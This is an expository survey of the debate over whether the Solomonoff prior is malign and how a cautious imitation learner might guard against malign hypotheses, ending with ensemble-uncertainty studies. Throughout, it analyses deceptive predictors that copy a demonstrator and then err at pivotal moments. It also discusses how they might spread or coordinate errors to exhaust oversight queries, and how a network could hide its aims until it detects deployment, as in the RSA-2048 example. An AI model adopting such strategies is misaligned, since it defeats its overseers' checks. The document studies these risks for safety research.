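Kosoy's rule keeps the number of questions manageable only if the malign-to-true ratio is small. The ratio should be small if a malign hypothesis about a bank clerk has to contain the whole true hypothesis plus a clause about when to deviate, because under a simplicity prior every extra clause lowers the weight. Christiano argues that the heaviest malign hypotheses would instead be short programs containing agents that work out for themselves what the clerk does. Such a program could be shorter than any direct description of the clerk.

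The argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, the simplicity prior over all computer programs. Christiano first made the argument in a blog post, and Mark Xu gives a fuller version in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

### Short programs with inhabitants

Xu begins with an invented programming language that ignores any letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. A program with 1,000 letters would normally take 10,000 keystrokes. But the underlying language, Python, has a command called exec that runs quoted text as a program. A programmer can type each letter of exec ten times and put the ordinary program in quotation marks, which takes about 1,040 keystrokes. The shortest program for nearly any task in this language uses this trick. If the language had safety features that ordinary Python lacks, all these programs would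 bypass them.

The shortest program that predicts what a person types might work by simulating another universe. Xu compares four programs, which simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, our universe from its beginning, and a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The universal prior depends on a program's length and not its running time, so a program that simulates a universe may have more prior weight than one that simulates only the Earth, because a universe's starting conditions are simpler to describe. Most of that program's length is probably the instruction that picks out this person's typing from everything else that happens.

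The fourth program may need less code for that instruction. Suppose a universe has simple laws and runs long enough for intelligent life to spread through it. The inhabitants discover that a short program describes their universe, so what they do affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. In Christiano's description, which the blogger nostalgebraist quotes in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), they look for places in other universes where someone is using the prior to make an important decision. They pick one at random, favoring places that matter more to them, and reproduce the data from there in whatever part of their universe the program reads as its output. When the decision comes, they can output a false prediction that serves their aims.

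The program needs no instructions for deception because the inhabitants themselves choose to deviate. This is Xu's answer to the objection that a hypothesis that deviates must be longer than one that doesn't.

Another objection is that inhabitants of different universes want different things, so their influence should cancel out. Xu replies that one simple universe may outweigh the rest, since prior weight falls exponentially with description length. If 100 universes were equally influential, each could interfere on a random 1% of occasions and leave the remaining occasions to the other universes.

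### What it costs to find the observer

Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total up to about 16 bytes and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

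The inhabitants also gain by ignoring everyone they have no interest in. Xu guesses that between one in a billion and one in a million universes use a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants' universe, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on those cases raises the inhabitants' weight there by the same factors, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. Participants in the debate call this gain the anthropic update.

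A rough calculation shows how easily a gap of 100 bits could arise. Singling out one cubic metre of the observable universe takes about 268 bits, and singling out one second of its history takes another 59. Suppose a true hypothesis about a camera has to include both, for a total of 327 bits. The inhabitants of the malign hypothesis's universe only have to choose among important decisions, which takes 30 bits if our universe contains a billion of those. That is 297 bits fewer, but the malign hypothesis also has to describe the inhabitants' universe, which adds 128 bits if the description is 16 bytes long. Both hypotheses have to describe our physics, so those bits cancel, and the malign hypothesis is 169 bits shorter.

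If the inhabitants' universe instead takes 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) to specify, the malign hypothesis is about 7,700 bits longer than the true one. Xu's range therefore allows both an enormous ratio and a negligible one. The only mathematical fact in the calculation is that each extra bit halves a program's weight. Nobody has proved that simple universes produce life or that the inhabitants would use resources to influence strangers, and the byte counts are guesses.

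### Four attempts at a repair

Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) goes through a series of attempts to remove the advantage. In her example, a person thinks in a sealed room for a year and then writes something down, and a group of people use a predictor to find out in advance what the person will write.

The universal prior assigns probabilities to streams of data regardless of what anyone uses the data for. The inhabitants do consider its use, so an obvious repair is a predictor that makes the anthropic update itself. It would treat itself as a physical device and estimate which device it is likely to be. But alien civilisations could then build great numbers of these devices and give them the same data as the real one, followed by a message of their choosing. If most devices with this history belong to aliens, a predictor that reasons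 correctly will predict the aliens' message.

The designers might tell the predictor to disregard simulations, but Taylor replies that the aliens could use real planets. Some of the many galaxies could hold "zoos", copies of Earth where nanobots control what the person in the room writes.

A zoo Earth has little influence on the rest of the universe, while the original might have a lot, so the predictor could weight each device by how much depends on its decisions. But the designers would have to know which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything. If their measure overrated some region of space, the aliens could give the zoo Earths access to it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right, and so was Christiano when she spoke to him.

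The remaining fix is to penalise computation. The speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, so it would penalise a hypothesis that simulates galaxies full of aliens. Taylor doubts that this is enough, because a hypothesis can reason abstractly about whether Earth is in a zoo without simulating one. A commenter objected that the hypothesis would still have to work out what the aliens want to determine its predictions.

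Xu describes a further difficulty that Hubinger raised. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a second program and then run it. Finding a fast second program may take so long that finding and running a slower one takes less time overall. So a penalty on total running time can still favour a second program that wastes time, and that program could use the time to plan.

Christiano thought that the severe penalty on computation in neural networks without weight sharing would probably work against malign hypotheses. Each step of computation in such a network has its own parameters, so each extra step of reasoning makes the hypothesis longer. Taylor suggests studying this case to see whether the argument extends to networks that reuse parameters.

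### A hundred bits in a trillion

Christiano and Cohen disputed how much longer the true hypothesis might be than a malign one in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. If models are a trillion bits long, Christiano would not be surprised if the true hypothesis needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one. That is one part in ten billion of its length, but it would give the malign hypothesis 2^100 times as much prior weight. He would be surprised if the two lengths agreed to within one part in a billion, or 1,000 bits, unless programs' skills were strictly separate from their values.

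This is a reason to expect a large gap, but it doesn't show which hypothesis is shorter. If the true hypothesis were 100 bits shorter, the ratio of the malign hypothesis's prior weight to the true one's would be 2^-100, and malign hypotheses would hardly matter.

Cohen's best guess was that the true hypothesis is shorter than malign ones. A malign hypothesis has to compute the truth, then determine when and how to depart from it. The subroutine that computes the truth is itself a hypothesis, and Cohen thought it must be simpler than the program that contains it.

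Christiano replied that a subroutine can be longer than the program that generates it. For example, listing the first million decimal digits of pi takes about 3.3 million bits, but a far shorter program can calculate all of those digits and then output them with one changed. A malign hypothesis might likewise generate an exact simulation of a person from a much shorter description.

The pi example also illustrates Cohen's side, because the program that leaves the digits alone is even shorter. Christiano had anticipated the reply that any reasoning the malign agent uses to compress the person can also go into an honest hypothesis. He considered this the central issue, because if the reply were right, designers could use the simplest hypothesis and inner alignment would need no further solution. Cohen answered that this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it was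 wrong.

The program for pi has no aims, so removing its last step does no harm. If an agent predicts well because it wants something, removing that aim may also remove its ability to predict, and an honest replacement may need a longer program. Neither Christiano nor Cohen had a proof, but Christiano thought Cohen's view was clearly wrong for unlimited computation, where agents would take over universes with simple physics. He thought it was probably wrong for smaller models too, but said someone should study that case more seriously.

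Cohen next guessed that the true hypothesis might be longer, but not by much. Christiano wondered whether "much" meant 0.01% or 0.00000001%. For a trillion-bit model, those are differences of 100 million bits and 100 bits.

Christiano also answered Cohen's point that a single malign hypothesis with high prior weight takes only one question to stop. He argued that one short program implies many others. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, a programmer can add up to 100 bits to it, even meaningless ones, and it will still have at least as much weight as the true hypothesis. There are about 2^100 ways to do this.

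The counting is correct, except that a program may need a few extra bits to ignore its padding. But variants with meaningless padding all make the same predictions, so one answer from the demonstrator eliminates them together. Padding adds questions for the demonstrator only if the extra bits change when the variants err. Christiano mentioned that the bits could be useful, and 20 bits can specify any one of a million occasions. Whether malign hypotheses would err on different occasions is a separate dispute.

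### Whether the inhabitants can control the output

Cohen also responded to Christiano's original post. He treats each hypothesis as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine calculates on its work tapes, where the inhabitants live, and writes its predictions on a separate output tape that it can never read, so nothing the inhabitants observe depends on the output tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, another machine with equal prior weight writes a 0 in the same situation, so the inhabitants cannot know which actions produce which predictions.

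They can infer only that if someone is still simulating them, their universe's output has matched the data so far. Cohen concludes that they should carry on as before, because a deliberate change would probably end the simulation.

The symmetry between 0 and 1 follows from how Cohen defines the prior. Christiano accepted it but denied that it protects anyone. The inhabitants can write the data in many places and many codes at once. Machines that read a code the wrong way round output nonsense and lose weight, while those that read it correctly gain. Only a tiny fraction need to read it correctly, because the true hypothesis also depends on a machine that happens to read one particular camera, which nobody designed to be easy to find.

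In the discussion that followed, Cohen estimated how many bits each step would take.

| What the program needs | Cohen's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Agents with goals | 18 |
| An output that starts only after the agents exist | 18 |
| Correct guesses about how to control the output | 40 |
| A decision to imitate the data behind important decisions | 15 |
| A decision to err on purpose | 5 |
| Total | 96 |
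| A program without agents that makes the anthropic update directly | 30 |

On these figures, the harmless program in the last row has 2^66 times the weight of the malign one. But Cohen gave wide ranges, including 18 to 100 bits for the harmless program, and at 100 bits it would be longer than the malign one. Christiano expected the harmless program to be long, because it has to describe the universal prior in a language that is itself part of the prior. He thought this would usually take far more bits than describing a simple universe where life evolves. Cohen thought the inhabitants of such a universe would face the same overhead.

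### A separate budget for locating the observer

Kosoy at first doubted that a large ratio could be a problem for AI in particular. She reasoned that the ratio should be large only if the laws of physics are much easier to describe as part of a malign simulation. In that case, she argued, we are almost certainly in such a simulation ourselves, and a bigger problem than AI is that the simulators will probably switch the simulation off once their attack is over.

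She later marked this argument as wrong. It left out the bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the world the learner's data come from. A malign simulation can explain very well why an AI is at exactly the point where an attack would be useful, even if it explains nothing about physics. The ratio can therefore be large without any sign of a simulation in the laws of nature.

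In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy illustrates this with a story in which seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid from a nearby village. Being in a simulation would explain this, since simulators would be interested in whoever makes the important decisions. A milkmaid in the same world, with the same physics, would have much less reason to believe she was in a simulation.

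Kosoy proposes a modified prior that weights the bridge rules separately from the laws of physics. To sample a hypothesis, one first draws a program, representing the laws of physics, from the universal prior. One then draws a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, which turns the program's output into observations. The automaton is usually large and randomly wired. It must be easy to run, but complicated wiring gets no less prior weight than simple wiring of the same size. A true hypothesis can therefore include a long description of where the camera is without losing much prior weight, so a malign hypothesis gains little by shortening that description.

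As Kosoy notes, the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor. Theorists usually ignore such factors, but this one could matter because the advantage of malign hypotheses is also "merely" a constant. She thought it should be possible to prove an agreement result for this prior, like the one she later conjectured in her research agenda, but she had only sketched the idea.

Christiano had once considered something similar but found a problem with giant universes that carry out every possible computation. The physics of such a universe has a short description, and the low-complexity bridge rule could then select any desired computation. Kosoy replied that the selection itself adds a lot of complexity. To pick out a program of n bits, the automaton needs roughly n particular states wired in a particular way. In a random automaton with m states, the chance of this is about m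 to the power minus n. For n = 50 and m = 1,000, that is 10^-150, while the program's own weight is about 10^-15.

Christiano remained wary of any attempt to write down the right prior. He could foresee flaws besides bridge rules, and he feared that an attacker could exploit anything the designers got wrong. Kosoy answered that not every flaw is exploitable. If a prior wrongly favours universes of some kind, attackers who evolved in one will tend to share the bias. They will then target universes like their own, which makes them worse at predicting ours. She expected most biases to affect the weights of malign and true hypotheses in similar ways.

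Christiano preferred to make the learner reason as well as the agents inside its hypotheses. If those agents could notice that some decisions matter more than others, the learner should too. He also asked whether anyone knew how to write down the efficient algorithm Kosoy hoped for, which would consider several plausible hypotheses without running them all. Kosoy had many ideas but said she was far from a solution.

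Christiano and Kosoy discussed bridge rules again in the comments on Xu's post. By then Kosoy had developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that needs no bridge rules. She said that malign hypotheses would still exist under it but would lose their astronomical advantage. Christiano doubted this was enough, because the attackers could still concentrate on decisions that give them influence. He estimated that a learner can protect itself by asking questions only if the true hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the best malign one. With a larger gap, malign hypotheses would have more than 99.9999999% of the weight. He also thought the universal prior's flaws were unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. They matter when a learner is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, which designers should avoid anyway.

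### The recent debate

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior is not essential to the problem. Kosoy had reached a similar view in her review. She thinks any learner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and reasons well enough to work out what other universes might contain.

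Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument and partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). He had assumed that if an ideal reasoner takes seriously the idea that it is in a simulation, people should too. He now accepts that a reasoner using the universal prior, unlike people, fails to expect its data to come from a device that someone built. It is therefore too surprised to find itself inside a robot and too ready to accept strange explanations. Wyeth reduces the question to whether the attackers' laws of physics take more bits to specify than a pointer to one particular predictor in our universe, and he leaves it open.

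Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. The attackers' universe must be simple, yet contain intelligent life and enough computing power to simulate ours. That life must also evolve fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify. And the inhabitants must care a lot about influencing universes they can never visit. He guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

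Wyeth also expects the threat to fade. The attackers would interfere at pivotal moments, which he assumes have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 moments can have a description shorter than ten bits, so pivotal moments become rare, and each one that passes without interference lowers the attackers' weight. But Wyeth concedes that they could have some influence for many years. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai argues that their weight need not fall at all. After each intervention, the attackers could stop the simulation and start a new one from our actual history, in which no intervention has happened yet.

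*Malign Prior Arguments*, a list that Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, contains ten posts on the subject. The newest is Wyeth's.

Some participants think the mistake bounds already answer the concern about malign hypotheses. A reviewer of Xu's post argued that with enough data the universal prior predicts as well as any program, so malign agents can make no further errors. Christiano replied that they can save their errors for important decisions on which the learner never gets feedback.

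The same disagreement came up in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter proposed a computable version of the universal prior that limits each program's length and running time, and pointed out that it has a similar mistake bound. Another replied that malign hypotheses can keep their total error well below any such bound and choose when to err. The second commenter said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the bounds would rule such hypotheses out.

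## Whether malign hypotheses would err together or one at a time

A learner may need only a few questions to eliminate an enormous number of malign hypotheses. If they all err on the same occasion, one answer from the demonstrator eliminates them all, but if each errs on a different occasion, the learner needs a separate question for each. Cohen and Christiano argued over which is more likely in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* and did not reach agreement.

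### One question or 999

Suppose the conservative imitator, with α below 1/1,000, has 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses about a bank clerk. One is true and the other 999 are malign. All of them make definite predictions, and each malign one errs exactly once, as Cohen assumed in the discussion.

The true hypothesis is never wrong, so its weight never falls below 1/1,000 and it always stays in the top set. Whenever a malign hypothesis errs, it disagrees with the true one, so the learner asks the clerk. If the clerk acts partly at random, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues guarantees that the true hypothesis still stays in the top set with probability at least 99% when α is 10^-5. The theorem assumes nothing about how the other hypotheses behave, so it holds no matter when they err. Unless α is too large, the timing of malign hypotheses' errors affects how many questions the learner asks but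 does not let a malign hypothesis cause something the clerk would never do.

The table shows how much the number of questions can vary.

| Malign hypotheses that err on each occasion | Questions with 1,000 hypotheses | Questions with a million hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | 1 |
| Half of those left | 10 | 20 |
| A tenth of those left | 50 | 115 |
| One | 999 | 999,999 |

The number of mistakes grows only logarithmically if some fixed share of the malign hypotheses errs each time, but linearly if they err one by one. The theorem on limited querying does not distinguish between these cases. For a choice between two actions with an α of 10^-5, its limit S is 4.8 × 10^19 in all four rows of the middle column.

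The learner has to ask even when 999 hypotheses agree and one disagrees, because the one that disagrees could be the true one, as in Christiano's example of the eight transfers.

In learning theory, the star number of a set of hypotheses measures how far errors can spread out. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) defines it as the size of the largest set of inputs where, for each input, some hypothesis differs from one central hypothesis on that input and agrees with it on all the others in the set. The paper uses the star number to bound how many answers a learner must request. In the example, the star number is 1 if all the malign hypotheses make the same error on the same transfer, and at least 999 if each errs alone. The set of all programs has an infinite star number, because for any list of occasions it contains programs that are wrong on just one of them. Such programs certainly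 exist, so the dispute is about how much prior weight they have.

An infinite star number can make a cautious learner abstain far too often. Suppose the clerk approves payments in at most two ranges of amounts, and payments in the second range are very rare. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses ranges like these to show that a learner that abstains whenever it is uncertain may keep abstaining in case a new example falls in the second range. The paper's alternative learns from its mistakes and makes at most four wrong predictions when there are two ranges. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves a trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions, using a set of hypotheses arranged as a tree. Accepting a few wrong answers to reduce abstentions doesn't help a designer if any one of them could be a catastrophe.

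### Cohen's case for bunching

Cohen expected many malign hypotheses to err at similar times because some occasions matter much more than others. A false prediction about a billion-dollar transfer would advance almost any aim more than one about a ten-dollar payment. The agents inside the hypotheses may want different things and so need to make different false predictions. One might name its own account as the recipient and another a charity's, but the clerk's answer eliminates both hypotheses.

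On this view, the number of questions grows linearly only with the number of hypotheses that err at scattered, moderately important moments. If 900 of the 999 malign hypotheses err on the ten most important transfers and the other 99 err separately, the learner asks 109 questions.

Cohen also argues that no individual malign hypothesis has an incentive to help spread out the errors. Spreading them out would use up the clerk's time and patience, which might eventually lead the operators to raise α. That would help the hypotheses that have not yet erred, but those that erred early would already have lost their weight and would gain nothing. Cohen therefore calls spreading out a public good among malign hypotheses, and compares those that err first to soldiers who face certain death so that the troops behind them can win. If they all wait for others to go first, none of them errs and the learner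 copies the clerk correctly.

Cohen also measures the burden differently, by the share of steps on which the learner asks a question rather than by the total number of questions. If 999 malign hypotheses err one at a time over a million transfers, the clerk has to answer about one question per thousand transfers. If the learner delays an attempt for long enough, that can count as a success for the designer by this measure, even if stopping the attempt still takes a question.

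### Christiano's case for spreading

Christiano replied that a capable agent would not err when it expects the learner to ask. Suppose so many malign hypotheses target one transfer that the learner will ask about it with probability 99.99%, so an error there succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If the learner asks about another transfer only half the time, an error there succeeds once in two attempts, and the first transfer is the better target only if success there is worth more than 5,000 times as much.

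Cohen objected that competition can leave everyone worse off, as when firms cut prices until nobody makes a profit. Christiano answered that those firms have nowhere else to sell. If there were more countries than firms, and the most attractive countries were too crowded for anyone to profit, a sensible firm would go elsewhere. He doubted that 99% of smart malign hypotheses would make the mistake of crowding together.

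In this argument, each agent looks for a time when few others err, for its own benefit. None has to make a sacrifice, so Cohen's point about public goods does not answer the argument. Cohen's better reply is that crowding may not affect the chance of getting caught. With definite predictions and a small enough α, a single error makes the conservative imitator ask. An agent that errs alone is then as certain to fail as one that errs with many others, so it has no reason to prefer erring alone. Christiano's argument applies to learners that let some disagreements pass without asking.

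### Two billion hypotheses and a billion questions

A learner with a limited budget of questions has to let some disagreements pass. Christiano considers one that will ask at most a billion questions and faces two billion capable malign hypotheses. His argument has four steps:

1. Rank all occasions by how much harm a false prediction could do, and take the top two billion.
2. The probabilities that the learner asks on these occasions add up to at most a billion, so they average at most one half. On at least one occasion, then, the learner asks with probability one half or less.
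3. A malign hypothesis that errs on that occasion succeeds at least half the time. The harm is at least as great as on the two-billionth occasion.
4. A capable hypothesis does at least this well. If its gain is the designer's loss, the designer should expect to lose at least half the harm available on the two-billionth occasion.

The arithmetic in the second step is correct, and a smaller example shows how the argument works. Suppose there are four transfers, worth $100 million, $50 million, $20 million and $10 million to a thief, and the learner can ask about two of them on average. Christiano's argument gives a minimum expected loss of $5 million, half the value of the smallest transfer. A learner that knew the four values could limit the loss to $12.5 million by choosing its probabilities as follows.

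| Value of the transfer | Probability of asking | Expected gain from erring there |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 87.5% | $12.5 million |
| $50 million | 75% | $12.5 million |
| $20 million | 37.5% | $12.5 million |
| $10 million | 0% | $10 million |

The three largest transfers are now equally good targets for a malign hypothesis, although one is worth five times as much as another. This supports Christiano's view that differences in importance need not make malign hypotheses err together. If they all targeted the largest transfer anyway, the learner could query it every time.

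How much the conclusion matters depends on how quickly the possible harm falls down the ranking. If a bank handles billions of payments but only a few thousand could ruin it, the two-billionth payment in the ranking might be worth a few dollars, and the argument then proves an expected loss of only a dollar or two. It proves a catastrophic loss only if there are more opportunities for catastrophe than questions the learner can ask.

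The third step also assumes that a hypothesis can err without changing the probability that the learner asks. Christiano acknowledged that this was a gap in his argument, which he said was not totally formal. To close it, he would have to show that there are enough malign hypotheses that no single one has much influence on when the learner asks.

Cohen's answer to this step was that the learner does not have to guess in advance which occasions are dangerous. The malign hypotheses make their predictions first, and the learner asks because those predictions disagree with others. If malign hypotheses err on only two of the four transfers, the learner asks about those two and the thief gets nothing.

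But if they err on all four, the learner needs four questions, so a budget of two is not enough. Likewise, two billion errors on separate occasions require two billion questions. Christiano's argument shows the danger of a fixed budget. The guarantee that the truth stays in the top set avoids this danger because the conservative imitator can ask as many questions as it needs.

### Coordination without contact

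Hubinger thought Cohen was assuming that malign hypotheses would coordinate badly, which seemed unlikely to him if they were highly capable. Cohen replied that they have only one chance to act and cannot interact. If two of them give up their best occasions to act so as to spread out, a third benefits just as much without giving up its own. Such defectors must exist in the prior, because anyone can write one as a program.

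Some theories of rational choice allow agents to cooperate without contact if each one's cooperation depends on what the others would do. Cohen did not think these theories would help here, because spreading out benefits cooperators and defectors alike.

Hubinger pointed out that one can also write down hypotheses that always cooperate. He imagined a group of them with more prior weight than the true hypothesis. They copy the demonstrator perfectly until the learner stops consulting the true hypothesis, then all err at once. He expected such a group to outlast the defectors. Cohen replied that cooperators win only if they get a larger share of the gains than defectors do. He compared this to fruit on public trees, which impatient people eat before those who wait for it to ripen can. He added that if cooperation does not arise naturally, a hypothesis needs extra code for it, which lowers its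 prior weight.

Another problem with Hubinger's plan is that the cooperators cannot push the true hypothesis out of the top set by waiting, because no observation can raise their weight relative to its weight while they copy it perfectly. Cohen replied that the true hypothesis never leaves the top set if α is low enough, and that if α is too high, the group would not have to wait long. With a low enough α, the learner has to ask only one question when the whole group errs at once. The group would make it ask the most questions by agreeing to err on separate occasions.

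Christiano thinks such agents might make agreements with each other. In the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he describes a civilisation that tries to influence people who use the universal prior. If its main rivals are other civilisations doing the same, he thinks it reasonably likely that they would strike bargains early in their history, and then use only enough resources to dominate the posterior together instead of wasting more on competing. He does not mention dividing up the occasions for errors, though a bargain could include that. Cohen rejects an earlier part of the story, because he does not believe the civilisation could work out how to control its universe's output.

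Agents that want the same things would not need to bargain. Another commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* suggested that a malign hypothesis might prefer a different one to take control if its own attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and failure would end the experiment. Cohen agreed that this was possible but expected it to be uncommon. He argued that an agent inside one malign hypothesis would probably find very little of value in our world, whether people or another malign hypothesis shaped it. He therefore expected hypotheses that reason this way to have much less total weight.

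Cohen's reply is strongest if malign hypotheses come from many unrelated worlds. In Christiano's padding argument, however, a vast number of them are variants of one short program. The agents in those variants could have the same history and aims, so each would benefit from any other's success, and the argument that nobody would volunteer would no longer apply. They could even spread out their errors without communicating if each used its own extra bits to choose when to err.

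## From an ideal Bayesian learner to trained neural networks

An ideal Bayesian learner can eliminate a thousand malign hypotheses with one question if they all err together, because the true hypothesis disagrees with them all. But nobody can run such a learner on a set of hypotheses rich enough to describe a person. Engineers instead train one neural network, or at most a few. If these networks all make the same error, there is no disagreement to prompt a question.

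### One model instead of a posterior

In the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, persuaded Hubinger that Cohen's ideal Bayesian represents the training process rather than the trained model. Hubinger then became more enthusiastic about the result but still thought that most of the danger lies in the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating.

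Gradient descent trains a neural network by starting from random parameters and repeatedly adjusting them slightly to reduce the error on the training data. Hubinger compares the outcome to MAP prediction, whose error bound grows as 1/w. In the conservative imitator, MAP prediction corresponds to setting α to 1, which leaves a single hypothesis in the top set.

Suppose some setting of a network's parameters would copy the bank clerk perfectly, so that realizability holds. If gradient descent finds a malign setting instead, nothing compares its predictions with those of the perfect copy, because the search never found that copy. Hubinger calls the existence of a correct model "cold comfort" in this case. Even the weak mistake bound for MAP prediction may not apply, since it assumes that the learner always finds the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, whereas gradient descent finds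 a model that is easy to reach from its starting point.

More computing power would not necessarily help, because Hubinger expects engineers with any amount of it to get better results from local search, which moves from one model to a similar one, than from weighing a huge population of models against each other. Cohen had a higher opinion of local search. He expected any search good enough to produce human-level intelligence to find every model that a person could think of. He found it hard to imagine that an agent could do science at a human level if it settled for the easiest model to find. A scientist has to think of several explanations before designing an experiment to tell them apart, and even understanding an ambiguous remark takes more than one guess.

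Hubinger answered that gradient descent does not itself need to consider many explanations. Evolution cannot do science, but it produced people who can, and gradient descent might likewise find a single network that considers many explanations internally. That would make the network a better predictor, but the comparison would happen inside the same network whose aims are in doubt.

### Looking for a second opinion

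Kosoy did not accept a sharp division between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate a Bayesian one, meaning that it learns from a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. Researchers would have to prove this for a particular algorithm, then modify the algorithm to ask for help when its confidence is low. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but doubted that useful error bounds would follow.

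She also suggested several ways to find out whether a plausible alternative model exists:

- Train several networks from different random starting points, or add noise during training, and check whether they agree.
- Evolve a population of networks and compare their predictions.
- Estimate confidence with a neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks.
- For each prediction, train another network to predict the opposite, and see whether it takes longer to train or needs larger parameters.

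The last method comes closest to searching the top set for a rival. If a network that names a different account fits the clerk's past behaviour almost as easily, the learner should ask the clerk. The method takes a lot of compute because it requires a new round of training for each prediction. Kosoy offered all these methods as heuristics without formal guarantees, and regarded the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning as a separate problem from inner alignment. Hubinger thought most of the existential risk comes from that lack of guarantees.

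### Practising in synthetic worlds

Kosoy's most developed suggestion was to train a network to recognise its own uncertainty. The network would practise on artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, where mistakes do no harm and the designer knows the true probabilities. It would receive no reward for asking. For a prediction, its reward would be

1 − (1 − δ) × max over i of (p_i + ε)/(q_i + ε),

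where p_i is the network's probability for outcome i, q_i is the true probability, and δ and ε are small numbers chosen by the designer. (They are unrelated to the δ and ε in her threshold rule.)

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a perfect prediction earns 0.1. If the network gives probability 1 to something that cannot happen, the fraction is 1,001 and the reward is about −900. One such error cancels out about 9,000 perfect predictions, so the network should answer only if the probability of making that error is below about one in 9,000. Kosoy said the formula was probably not quite right but that something similar might work.

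Hubinger objected that a network trained on this reward might not end up optimizing for it. The conservative imitator takes only actions that the true hypothesis allows, whereas here there is one network and nothing to check it against. Kosoy replied that the designer can compare the network's score with the best possible score, and that a near-perfect score over many worlds is evidence of safety.

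A malign network could also get a near-perfect score if it can tell when training has ended. Hubinger's example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. A malign network can behave well until it sees the factors, which it can check by multiplying them. Its designer cannot use the factors in a test without first finding them.

Kosoy answered that a network trained only on synthetic worlds cannot recognise the real one, because the real world is another draw from the same prior. If the network runs without failure in n synthetic worlds, each for as long as it will later run in reality, the probability that it fails in the next one is about 1/n. Hubinger thought that a useful system would have to read real text, from which it would learn the year and much else. He also doubted that training on generic synthetic data would produce a network capable enough to compete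 with others.

Kosoy argued that a malign predictor must represent both the truth and its own false answer. She reasoned that if a search is powerful enough to find such a predictor, an equally powerful search should be able to find one that uses this knowledge to ask for help.

Hubinger responded with a simple model in which a malign predictor and a well-behaved one share the same planning machinery and differ only in their objective. A planner with almost any objective can behave well in training if doing so helps it survive. A planner that behaves well because it has the intended objective must contain that whole objective, which is probably long. If the intended objective takes 1,000 bits and some malign objective takes 50, the malign planner has 2^950 times as much prior weight.

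Kosoy agreed that a network can go wrong this way when circumstances change, but said this did not apply to her proposal, because her reward has a short description and circumstances do not change under realizability. The two then agreed that their disagreement depended on realizability, which Hubinger doubted would hold in practice.

Even if realizability holds, the true hypothesis's prior weight matters. A clean record in synthetic worlds limits a network's average failure rate over the prior. If the real world has prior weight w, the failure rate there can be up to 1/w times the average. For a world that takes 40 bits to describe, a million clean runs do not rule out that the network always fails in the real world, and limiting its failure rate there to 1% would take about 10^14 clean runs. This is a worst case. A network that succeeds in a million varied worlds has probably learned something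 that applies in others, but Kosoy's argument does not prove it.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, is the easiest of Kosoy's suggestions to try. A commenter on Cohen's post worried that the networks might all make the same errors, and that none might resemble the demonstrator, because they have the same architecture and training data and therefore the same biases. The commenter thought an ensemble would be safer than a single network but would only reduce the problem. Cohen agreed that the errors might be correlated and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning. Hubinger made a similar point about the networks' behaviour in general, and thought that larger networks would differ from each other even less.

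Recent experiments show that disagreement is a useful but unreliable warning sign. *RADMI* (2026) compares six ways of predicting where an image model mislabels pixels. An ensemble's uncertainty correlated most strongly with the actual errors, at 0.715 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.493 for a standard measure based on a single network's probabilities.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder for ensembles. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tests ensembles trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. On new photographs of the same kind, the ensembles were right 95.2% of the time, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On heavily corrupted photographs, accuracy fell to 57.5% and the average gap grew to 20.6 points. The ensembles still did better than the alternatives, including at telling the familiar photographs from pictures of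 house numbers. But the members of BatchEnsemble, a design that saves memory by sharing most parameters among members, hardly disagreed in any of the tests.

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) used three networks with different random seeds to outline brain tumours in medical scans. When the experimenters corrupted the scans, the networks disagreed more, but a single network's confidence did not reflect the change. However, the disagreement was so small that only its relative rise was informative. A designer therefore could not simply set a fixed level of disagreement above which the system should ask a doctor, and a cautious learner needs some rule of this kind.

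Engineers have seen the weakness the commenter described. According to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, when the members of an ensemble converge to similar solutions, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low even if their shared prediction is wrong.

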